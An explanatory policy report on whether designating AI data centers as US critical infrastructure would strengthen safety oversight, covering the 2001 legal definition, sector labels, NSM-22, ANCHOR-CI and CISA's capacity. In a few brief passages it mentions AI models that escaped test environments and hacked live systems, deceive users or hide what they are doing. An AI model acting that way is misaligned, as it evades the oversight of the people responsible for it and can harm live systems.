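# What critical infrastructure designation of AI data centers would mean for safety oversight

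## What does it mean to call something critical infrastructure?

Governments call systems and assets critical infrastructure when their loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy, public health or safety. Common examples are power grids, water works, telephone networks and payment systems. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so the status is largely a way for a government to take an official interest in property it doesn't own. Oversight varies widely, from inspections and binding orders in some industries to little more than invitations to meetings in others.

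Think tanks and advocacy groups now want the same status for AI data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. They mostly cite the risks of sabotage, power failure and theft. But an AI model can also do harm when nothing has gone wrong at the data center, for instance by helping someone break into a hospital's network. Safety oversight means outside scrutiny of such harm, with the power to require changes. Whether critical infrastructure status would increase or reduce that oversight depends on what the status does in law. In the United States, the legal starting point is a definition that Congress wrote in 2001.

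### The American definition

The idea of critical infrastructure came from war planning. During the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Allied strategists tried to identify the industrial plants the enemy's economy could not do without. In 1998 President Clinton applied the idea at home with a directive on protecting the systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". Congress put a definition into law weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidential directives have since divided the country's infrastructure into sectors, now numbering 16, from dams to financial services.

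Section 5195c of title 42 of the U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security or economy, or on the health or safety of the public. Serious damage to any one of these is enough.

Whether something counts as critical infrastructure depends on how badly the country would suffer from losing it. For a power station, the test considers the effects of losing the station and ignores any harm it does while running, such as through its smoke. An AI data center would qualify if so many hospitals, banks and military units relied on it that an outage would be debilitating. If the same data center ran a model that helped terrorists design a pathogen, that would not affect whether it qualified, because the site would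 still be working properly. This would remain true if the model itself were included as a "virtual" asset, because the test would then be how much the country would suffer from losing the model.

The same section states a national policy that disruptions of critical infrastructure should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental", and that government should pursue this in partnership with companies. This policy doesn't change any official's powers, but it favors keeping infrastructure running. On a literal reading, an official who switched off a data center because the model inside was dangerous would have caused the kind of disruption that Congress wanted to be rare.

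Officials have since used slightly wider words. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates critical infrastructure protection, lists 55 "national critical functions", chosen because their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, uses "disruption or malfunction". Someone could argue that these words cover a model that deceives its users, because such a model is malfunctioning. That seems a fair reading for a corrupted model that hospitals depend on, but it is a stretch for a model that does exactly what a malicious customer asks, because nobody who depends on the service has lost anything.

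### Three things that people call designation

Arguments about "designating" data centers go wrong easily, because the word covers three different official acts.

One meaning is the sector label, which the president gives to a whole industry by directive. Each labeled sector has a lead agency, officially its Sector Risk Management Agency, which runs partnerships with companies that identify themselves as members. The Congressional Research Service describes these partnerships as voluntary and generally nonregulatory. CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists them in arguing for a sector that would cover AI. The entities in the sector must share common functions, disrupting them must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the sector-wide risks, and the sector must stand to gain from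 coordination. "Sector-wide risks" could cover dangers from AI models, though the group applies the phrase to threats against them.

A label with no duties attached can still gain legal force if another authority adopts it. In March 2020, CISA published guidelines on which workers counted as critical infrastructure staff, to help states decide who could keep working during the COVID-19 closures. CISA called the guidelines advisory, but some business leaders cited them as grounds for staying open, and some states wrote them into their closure rules, which gave them legal force in those states.

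Designation can also mean putting a particular company or site on a list. A 2007 statute requires the Department of Homeland Security to keep a classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic. That list has had a troubled history. NSM-22 added a list of companies, the Systemically Important Entities. CISA explains in *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* that this list will guide which infrastructure gets federal attention first. President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in 2025, so the list may not survive in that form, but CISA's thinking has, if anything, moved further toward listing. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that officials now want to identify the specific systems whose compromise would do the most damage and stop treating entire industries as critical.

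The remaining sense is a statute, or a rule made under one, that imposes duties. Pipelines were labeled critical infrastructure for years before the Transportation Security Administration imposed binding cybersecurity duties on their operators. Congress gave the agency power to regulate pipeline operators in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, but for years the agency chose to work with the industry on voluntary standards instead. In 2021, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency used its power to issue directives. These required operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments.

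A duty can also apply without a listing. Under the reporting rule CISA proposed in 2024, a company in a designated sector could have to report cyber incidents simply because it exceeded a certain size, even if no single system or asset it owned met the 2001 definition.

### Protection of the facility, and protection from it

Protection of a facility means rules against attack, theft and failure, while protection from a facility means rules against harm that the site or its products do to the public. A chemical plant that stores chlorine next to a town needs both. Attackers might blow it up or steal from it, so it needs fences, guards and locked-down control systems. It might also leak on an ordinary working day because a valve has corroded. Fences can't prevent that, so the plant also needs maintenance schedules, limits on how much chlorine the owner may store, and an inspector who can insist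 on both.

Protecting a facility's owner and protecting the public can overlap. A guard who stops a thief from taking chemicals to make a bomb does both. Similarly, a trained AI model's weights are a very large file of numbers, and whoever steals that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Better security would therefore make the public safer, but it would do nothing about a model that its own developer released too early or one that behaves in ways the developer did not intend.

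Owners and regulators also have different interests. An owner mostly wants the facility protected, and may object only to the cost. Protecting others from the facility restricts how the owner runs the business, and may mean closing it for a while.

Most of the case for designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure concerns protecting the facilities. For example, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) bases its argument on "continuity of compute", meaning that data centers should keep operating through attacks and accidental failures. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from safety oversight.

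In some industries, a single regulator handles both kinds of protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the defense of reactors against attack and enforces extensive safety and reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service traces many of those requirements to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nearly two decades before the Clinton directive on critical infrastructure.

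### What an AI data center is, and who runs it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that run hardware specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. As a rule of thumb, buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart count as one site. Companies use these sites to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. Frontier compute means the largest clusters of AI chips, which are used for the most capable models.

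The company that runs the data center is the operator. The company that trains the model and decides how people may use it is the developer. They are often different companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips and develop models as well. SpaceX, whose AI business is called SpaceXAI, does both and also rents capacity to competitors. Epoch AI publishes the owner and the users of the biggest sites, and the five largest by power look like this:

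| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

As the last two columns show, a designation could miss some of the companies that use a data center. If Congress placed a duty on data center owners, the duty at Abilene would fall on Oracle, although OpenAI makes the decisions about the models that run there. At Prometheus it would fall on Meta, which both owns the site and makes the decisions about its models there. At Colossus 2 it would reach only one of the three companies using the building. NSM-22 is slightly broader, since its list can include organizations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" critical infrastructure,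 but whether a tenant controls a data center in that sense is debatable.

Regulators take an interest in frontier compute partly because of its size. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and Colossus 2 has the capacity to draw 50 percent more than that for its computing hardware alone. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, so a regulator could reach most of it through five companies.

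A large AI data center is also hard to hide. Someone can copy a model onto disks and carry it away, but a site that draws as much power as a city needs land, permits, substations and a lot of visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a private group with no legal powers, has used satellite images, public permits and other open sources to track 99 sites in the database it launched with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its power estimates are rough, with about 80 percent of them falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure by its own assessment, and sites under 100 megawatts are harder to spot.

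Size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. A rule that covered every large AI data center would probably also cover a lot of ordinary work, as the title of Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* indicates. A single site may also run many jobs for several customers, and a satellite image of the roof doesn't show which of them is training a new model. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any size threshold that Congress wrote into a statute would soon cover far more sites than its drafters intended.

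### The powers that matter

The effect of any designation on safety oversight depends on which powers come with it. The four most important are the powers to inspect, require reports, order operations to stop or continue, and keep information secret.

Inspection is the power to enter a site, look at records and test a company's claims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has strong inspection powers, but federal chemical security inspectors can now visit only by invitation because their program lapsed in 2023. Reporting is a company's duty to tell the government about certain events. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies to report cyber incidents and ransomware, but it is unclear how officials would treat a report of a model misbehaving with no intruder involved.

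A facility can receive two opposing kinds of binding order. A stop order requires it to cease or limit operation, and a continuity order requires it to keep running or restore service. American law already lets the Secretary of Energy order grid operators to take emergency measures after the president declares a grid security emergency. Protecting people from a facility requires an official who can issue a stop order, but critical infrastructure law may give few officials that power because its stated aim is to keep disruption rare.

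The government can withhold information from the public because it concerns critical infrastructure. Under a 2002 statute, the Department of Homeland Security keeps details of vulnerabilities and security incidents confidential when companies share them in good faith. Companies disclose more to the government when they know that competitors, attackers and journalists will not see what they share, but outside researchers also lose access to it.

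## Are AI data centers designated in the United States, and who wants them to be?

As of December 2026, AI data centers have no critical infrastructure sector of their own in the United States. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that data centers and cloud services fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under the communications sector. CISA is the lead agency for both. But the last public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, and Montgomery complained that even Congress doesn't know where CISA thinks data centers fit.

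Data center companies already take part in some of the voluntary work. Scott Algeier, who runs a group through which technology companies share warnings about hackers, told the same hearing that the group has a section for data centers. CISA had wanted to meet with that section while studying how data centers and other infrastructure depend on each other. Algeier said the meetings never took place because government shutdowns had sent the CISA team home.

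CISA's clearest statement on the subject came in June 2026, when its acting director, Nick Andersen, told an airport security conference that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," giving communications networks and data centers as examples. GovCIO Media reported that he did not extend this to AI itself, which he described as a capability that infrastructure produces. On that view, the data center at Abilene might count as critical infrastructure, but the OpenAI models running inside it would not. Andersen was expressing an opinion, and his remark did not designate anything as critical infrastructure.

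No announcement since September has changed the position, and the news about CISA makes a new sector look less likely. Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, reported that Andersen wanted staff who could "pivot from day to day". In November, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from public discussion of the president's new group on AI risks. President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to run the agency. LoSapio would inherit an organization that has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

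AI companies might also be added to an existing critical infrastructure sector, without creating a new one. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, a program for convening meetings between government and infrastructure companies. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at the department, told the news site CyberScoop that the program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, August). If so, the director could put OpenAI or a data center operator into the information technology sector without waiting for the president or Congress. Since the program exists to hold meetings, joining a sector this way would probably let a company take part in them but give it few new duties.

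### The strikes and the outage

On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) counts three sites, while Montgomery counts two. *Securing the Stack* calls the attack the first publicly confirmed military strike on data centers capable of running AI. Iran said it wanted to find out what the centers were doing for its enemy's military and intelligence services. According to Montgomery, one strike caused little disruption, but the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without access to transportation, food delivery and financial services.

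The October 2025 outage began with an accidental fault in the domain name service, which translates website names into addresses that computers can use. The fault spread through one region of Amazon's cloud. The payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Snapchat had outages, and AT&T, Delta Air Lines and some global banks were also disrupted. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Montgomery argued that a deliberate attack would have lasted longer and done more damage.

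One region could cause so much trouble because so many companies rent from the same few suppliers. Montgomery put the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63 percent. That figure comes from a worldwide ranking of cloud providers, so it describes the cloud business in general. For frontier compute, Epoch AI's estimate of 71 percent across five owners is a better guide.

Both events are good evidence that cloud data centers matter to everyday life, but weaker evidence that AI data centers do. People mostly lost access to payments, rides and messages, which would have failed in much the same way if those buildings had never run an AI model. If a drone hit a site used only to train a new model, the developer might lose months of work, but banking would not be immediately disrupted. Supporters of designation therefore also need to argue that other industries are coming to depend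 on AI models as they already depend on the cloud.

### Who has asked for what

The idea reached Congress at the April 2026 hearing, where the witnesses accepted more in conversation than they had requested in writing. In written testimony, Montgomery recommended a 17th sector for space systems, such as satellites and their ground stations, with NASA as its lead agency. For data centers, Montgomery asked only that Congress require CISA to explain where they fit among the existing sectors. The other three witnesses' written testimony didn't request a data center sector either.

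The discussion at the hearing went further. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that all the witnesses said yes when Representative Vince Fong asked whether Congress should copy Britain, which treats data centers, space and telecommunications as separate sectors. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association for network companies, saw some benefit in data centers having their own coordinating council. Agreeing with a friendly question from a member of Congress is a weaker endorsement than a written recommendation, but the answers suggest that the industry groups represented there would not have opposed a new designation.

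The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, was more concerned with who would be in charge. In remarks that ClearanceJobs quoted, he said it isn't clear under the current system which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack on a data center.

In June, the American Security Project directly asked for AI data centers to become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as lead agency, more money and staff for CISA, and federal minimum standards for cyber and physical security. It also wants faster permits for power plants and at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing by 2030, reasoning that a country with spare capacity can lose a site without losing the service. It asks for $2 billion of extra spending on defenses over the same period, so most of the money it seeks would help the industry grow.

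One of its worries does concern harm a data center could do to others. Hackers who controlled a site's workload could make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, and the disturbance might spread across the grid. A regulator who dealt with that risk would be protecting the public from the facility, but the danger comes from the electrical load and would be the same whatever model the site was running.

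In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for something much wider. Its AI sector would have four parts:

- **Models and software.** This covers the design and training of models, their weights, and the systems that developers use to evaluate models and align them with human intentions.
- **Computing facilities.** This is the part that includes data centers.
- **Hardware.** This covers chip design, chip factories and their suppliers.
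- **Delivery.** This covers the platforms through which customers use the models.

It would even count the power plants and transmission lines that companies build specifically for a data center campus.

At a site such as Abilene, the American Security Project's sector would cover the data center, where Oracle supplies the computing. The broader sector would also cover OpenAI, as the developer, and the designer of the chips. Of these proposals, only the broader sector clearly covers developers that rent the computers they use.

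Even so, developers are included mostly because their models are valuable targets. The threats that Americans for Responsible Innovation puts first are attacks on AI systems, flaws in one model that spread to everything built on it, and other industries' growing dependence on AI. It lists the systems for evaluating and aligning models among the assets to protect. It also recommends funding AI safety and security research, which could help with dangerous models but would not give officials the power to stop a release. The opening of CyberScoop's article about the proposal mentioned models that had escaped their test environments and hacked live systems, a danger that protecting model weights from theft would not address.

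### CISA's four tests, applied

CISA's first test for a new sector is that its members share common functions. AI data centers seem to pass easily because they all supply computing. But ordinary cloud data centers supply computing too, and some sites do both kinds of work, so it is hard to decide which sites to include. Limiting the sector to sites with specialized AI chips, as Epoch AI does, would leave out many of the data centers that banks and airlines rely on, and those data centers have the best-documented record of disruptive failure. If the sector included every data center, it would no longer be specific to AI.

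Disruption of the sector must also be debilitating. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, meaning that a model's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. It also reports that 60 percent of American infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but an operator can adopt AI without depending on it. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters can write its own for a day, while a hospital that has reorganized its work around AI reading its scans may struggle to go back.

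A better argument is that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so a customer who loses one provider may find that the others have no room. This argument is convincing for the large sites that serve models to hospitals, banks and the military, but much weaker for sites that mainly train new models. Owners can switch a site from one use to the other, though, so a designation based on current use might soon be out of date.

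The third test is whether existing rules fail to manage the risks. The American Security Project points out that FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, covers only systems that the government uses, and that no federal law requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. These are real gaps, but some of the failure lies in how CISA has run the existing sectors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged CISA in 2021 to assess whether its support for the communications sector was working. According to Montgomery, CISA still hasn't done so. Moving data centers into a sector under CISA would not fix this, because the same agency would be in charge, and it would have another plan to keep up to date.

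Finally, the sector must stand to gain from coordination. Data center owners plausibly would, since they buy from the same suppliers and face the same attackers. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told ClearanceJobs that owners would likely benefit from sharing risks and responding to incidents together. Recently, though, there has been little coordination to join. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security disbanded the council that gave coordination meetings legal protection, and Algeier testified that the industry's sector councils had not met with their lead agencies in over a year. ANCHOR-CI is supposed to fill the gap, but Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop it was still an open question whether it would improve on what it replaced.

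A reasonable official could find that large AI data centers pass the tests for designation, especially those that serve models to customers. But passing them doesn't automatically lead to designation, as advocates for space systems have found.

### Why space is still waiting

In 2021, in a report that Congress had ordered, CISA acknowledged that space systems should be a critical infrastructure sector. The case was strong, because satellites time financial transactions, synchronize the power grid and guide ships and aircraft. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia attacked a commercial satellite network that Ukraine relied on. But when President Biden replaced the earlier critical infrastructure directive with NSM-22 in April 2024, the list stayed at 16 sectors and did not include space.

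The best available explanation comes from people who followed the dispute, and it is more about which agency would lead than whether a space sector has merit. Space systems cut across several existing sectors, and CISA, NASA, the Department of Commerce and the Pentagon all help govern them. Hayden, who took part in the effort to create a space sector, told CyberScoop that the documents are very difficult to finish because everyone in government has to agree on which agency is primary. Montgomery reports that critics also call a space sector too complex because it is so entangled with the others, and replies that this is why someone should be in charge.

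The bioeconomy, the part of the economy built on biotechnology, also stayed off the list in 2024, with much less public argument. Designating it would pose a similar difficulty, because biotechnology is spread across health care, farming and chemicals, which already have sectors and lead agencies.

Hayden expects the same kind of turf war over AI. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have played larger roles than usual in AI policy under Trump, and the Department of Energy has an obvious interest in data centers because they can draw as much power as a city. Data centers have one advantage over space because CISA already leads both of the sectors they partly belong to. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA was the natural choice because it is used to working across departments. That argument would be more persuasive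 if the White House had given CISA a visible place in its AI task force.

### The sceptics

Several sceptics accept that data centers are critical but doubt that a label would achieve much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". CISA's staffing and funding problems lend this complaint some support. According to Montgomery, the agency has a vacancy rate of 40 percent in key areas, and the president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $707 million. Press reports put the staff cuts in the division that worked with industry as high as 95 percent. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that former officials and industry leaders fear CISA can no longer help utilities and banks prepare for AI-driven attacks.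 Giving it a 17th sector without more staff would stretch it further. Kolasky thinks CISA is well placed to lead, but also worries that the existing 16 sectors work so differently that "function like the others" would be no guide.

A deeper objection is that the framework is the wrong base for regulating AI. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Critical Risks*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that officials built the sectors after the September 11 attacks to share information, so it made sense to include almost everybody. The chemical sector covers perfume and bookbinding, and the commercial facilities sector covers casinos. Three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the American economy, according to CISA. If Congress attached strict duties to membership, it would regulate a vast number of companies it never meant to target and leave officials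 to decide which ones to prioritize. Mittelsteadt saw the 2022 law on cyber incident reporting as an early, fairly low-stakes example.

Mittelsteadt was writing about the use of AI inside power grids and water plants, two years before anyone made these proposals, so the objection applies only in part. It is weak against a sector limited to very large AI data centers, which have few owners. It is stronger against the sector that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes, where a duty written with OpenAI in mind could also apply to a company that makes parts for chip factories. Congress could avoid this by writing the duty for named types of company, but then the sector label would do very little to determine who has the duty.

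Some skeptics of designation still expect it to happen in some form. Hayden predicted in CyberScoop that at least frontier models would one day count as critical infrastructure, in a new or existing sector. Kolasky expects the same of data center operators and of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

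## What would the American label change by itself?

The sector label is the easiest kind of designation to grant because a president can add a sector by signing a directive, without a vote in Congress. If a president signed one for AI data centers, Oracle would still run the data center at Abilene, OpenAI would still decide what its models did there, and neither company would have a new legal duty. Most of the new work would go to federal agencies.

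### After the signature

The directive would name a lead agency, probably CISA, which already fills that role for nine sectors. Under duties that Congress expanded in 2021, lead agencies must help owners and operators identify and reduce threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. Those duties fall on the agency, and a company can decline the help.

NSM-22, President Biden's 2024 memorandum, gives an idea of the timetable. Each lead agency had 30 days to appoint a senior official for its sector, 180 days to explain how it would do the job, and 270 days to write a risk plan, which it would update every two years.

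Companies in the new sector could form a coordinating council, and the agencies that deal with them could form a matching one. The councils would share information and give advice. Oracle could choose whether to join. OpenAI might not be invited if the sector covered only the companies that run data centers.

The risk plan would describe how the government intends to help the sector, so it would not bind companies either. It might also take a long time to arrive. CISA gave federal auditors a new plan for the communications sector in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find a public copy the following spring. The last finished national plan dates from 2013, and the department did not issue a new one in 2025 as it had promised.

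Threat intelligence may be the most useful thing the label offers. In NSM-22, Biden told the director of national intelligence to assess threats to critical infrastructure, report each year on how well agencies share what they know, and write guidance on warning about specific, credible threats. A data center's owner would want to know, for example, if a foreign military was studying its cooling system. Better warnings would help protect the facility, but the government would learn nothing from them about the models inside.

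CISA also offers free cybersecurity and physical security services. These matter much more to a rural water utility than to Microsoft or Amazon, which can pay for their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the government's partnership programs have drawn little interest, while others seem to have helped build active communities.

None of these steps requires a company to do anything. The incident reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024 comes closest to an exception, because it uses the sectors to help decide whom it covers. But that rule is based on a statute, and data centers already fall partly within two sectors.

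### Memorandum 22 and its list

Since the Clinton directive of 1998, presidents had relied mainly on voluntary partnerships to protect critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), Biden moved away from that approach in NSM-22. He ordered agencies with regulatory powers to use those powers to set minimum requirements for "security and resilience" and to find ways to hold companies to them.

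But a memorandum can't give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. The law firm Freshfields pointed out in *New Federal Policy Creates Path Forward for Mandatory Requirements* (2024) that the memorandum relied on the government's reading of its existing authority. Where that authority fell short, lead agencies were to draft requests to Congress. Their review of the gaps was due on January 25, 2025, five days after Trump took office. A new AI sector would have the same problem, because CISA has no general power to regulate the companies it supports.

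Freshfields reported that the memorandum's list of Systemically Important Entities would not be public. Companies on it would get priority for federal help but no new duties. Biden set no deadline for the list, and the memorandum contains no standard way to measure which companies matter most.

That last omission looks serious given what happened to earlier lists. The Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring the separate classified list. In May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 in the top tier. Even so, CISA and others told federal auditors that the results were of little use.

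Officials had chosen those assets by estimating deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation and the effect on national security. An AI data center would probably qualify only on economic loss or national security, since losing one would rarely force a town to evacuate. None of the four measures would count harm done by a model working normally.

It is uncertain how long NSM-22 will last. In March 2025, Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy aimed at giving states and local governments more responsibility. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had not made the resulting policy documents available by March 10, 2026. In April, Montgomery still described the review as something the administration had announced. NSM-22 therefore appears to remain in force, but Trump shows little commitment to it.

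CISA has been choosing priority companies in another way. In November 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, told CyberScoop that the agency had picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems. As Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, a government working group first identified the companies that provide the most important functions. CISA then compared them with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, and approached the companies that appeared in both.

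An AI data center operator could already be one of the 100, since Starks named none of them. The method doesn't require an AI sector. The talks also extend to a company's suppliers. At a port, in Andersen's example, CISA would speak to the energy and telecommunications providers as well as the port operator. The same approach at a data center would include the local utility, but the topics Andersen described were isolating systems and recovering from attacks.

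### ANCHOR-CI

For almost 20 years, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council allowed companies and officials to meet in private and give the government joint advice. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025, and the oil and gas industry then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government.

The department launched the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026, with a seven-page notice. It remains an advisory body, as the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice (2026) makes clear, and its recommendations go to the secretary of homeland security through CISA's director. It has four types of council:

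| Council | What it is for | Where AI data centers might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Companies and agencies in one official sector | Information technology or communications now, or a council of their own if a president creates a sector |
| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors | Talks with utilities about power supply |
| Industry | Industries that span several sectors | A data center council, with no new sector needed |
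| Regional | Risks that one area shares | Places where many data centers stand close together |

The third type weakens the case for a label because some supporters of designation want data centers to have their own coordinating council, and CISA can now create one without asking the president for a sector. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, lists data center operators and cloud companies among the industries that have not fit clearly into any sector. Murray now runs a nonprofit that promotes cooperation across sectors, so she has a stake in the new approach, but she is right about the gap.

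CISA also has more control over who takes part. Industries used to choose their own representatives. Lead agencies can now recommend members, but CISA's director approves them, can remove them and can appoint others. According to AFCEA, an association for defense and technology professionals, members can include companies in emerging industries. Matt Hayden was referring to this power when he said the director could add individual companies to existing sectors. Adding OpenAI this way would give it a seat on the information technology council, but OpenAI could choose not to take part, and its models would not become critical infrastructure in law.

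Companies may be reluctant to speak freely in these meetings because the new notice leaves out the liability protection that the old council gave participants. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that executives could previously discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health companies, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies quiet.

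FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from Montgomery's think tank, seems to contradict this by stating that ANCHOR-CI preserves the old legal protections. The brief describes exemptions from the law that normally opens advisory meetings to the public, and ANCHOR-CI does keep those. The exemptions would keep reporters out of meetings, but they would not stop a regulator or a rival from using what a company had said there.

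The gap could matter more for AI than for most industries. When five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, a meeting about shared weaknesses brings together the main competitors, and their antitrust lawyers will be careful. A broad legal shield would encourage the companies to talk, but could also make it harder for a regulator to act on a company's admission that a model had escaped its controls.

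Much else about ANCHOR-CI is unsettled. Murray notes that the notice leaves out many of the rules on ethics, meetings and record keeping in the old council's charter. The department set up ANCHOR-CI for two years, with an option to renew.

### Could CISA do the job?

CISA, the agency that would probably lead an AI sector, has shrunk a great deal. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the Trump administration had cut 1,000 people and $385 million from the agency, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive had reported in June that those who left included key AI security experts.

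CISA has started hiring again. In September, it was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. That would replace about a quarter of the staff it has lost. Its funding may not last, though. Congress was on course to give CISA $2.6 billion before the White House proposed its cut for 2027. Montgomery calculates that the proposal would leave just over $2 billion, and recalls that John Katko, the former senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, thought CISA should have a $5 billion budget.

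Other interruptions have delayed CISA's work. The Department of Homeland Security went without funding from February 14 to April 30, 2026, and CISA (2026) had to cancel public meetings on its incident reporting rule. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Michael LoSapio, the current nominee, promised senators an analysis of the agency's gaps (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). But a Democrat and a Republican both plan to delay the vote over his remarks about the January 6 attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

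Andersen says CISA is ready for AI work. In June he told a conference that anyone who searched Trump's executive order on AI security for the agency's name would "see us all over" it. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told Axios in May that CISA lacked "the bench strength" even to take part properly in discussions of AI policy. CISA's strategic plan, published in October, gives Daniel's view some support because it mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

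With a label alone, CISA would have to run a council, write a plan and pass on warnings, but it would not have to judge any model. It could probably manage this with the new staff, though perhaps late. Overseeing developers would be much harder because it would take people who can test whether a model helps users make weapons or hides what it is doing, and CISA's main expertise is in defending networks and buildings. CISA has some regulatory experience from its former chemical security inspections. Congress could build on that, but it would have to provide the specialists as well as the powers.

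### Ceremony or foundation

Some of the strongest evidence that a label would be symbolic comes from advocates of designation. Montgomery told Congress that designating space systems was "not about regulating the industry" and that NASA, his proposed lead agency, should not get a regulatory role. Supporters of designating an AI sector may have to give companies a similar assurance. The arrangements that come with a label are also easy to undo. A homeland security secretary abolished the old council system after nearly 20 years, and a new president can rescind NSM-22 without Congress.

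The other view is that a label gives lawmakers a basis for later legislation. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2022) would have added the designation of systemically important entities to the Homeland Security Act. It did not become law, but two years later Biden created a similar list by memorandum and told agencies to identify the powers they lacked. Once a sector exists, lawmakers can refer to it in a bill to define who must comply, and they can put its lead agency in charge.

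Pipelines only partly support the view that the label leads to binding rules. Binding cybersecurity requirements followed the label, but the power to impose them came from an act of Congress, and officials used it only after the Colonial Pipeline attack prompted them to. A serious AI incident might prompt similar action whether or not data centers were a designated sector.

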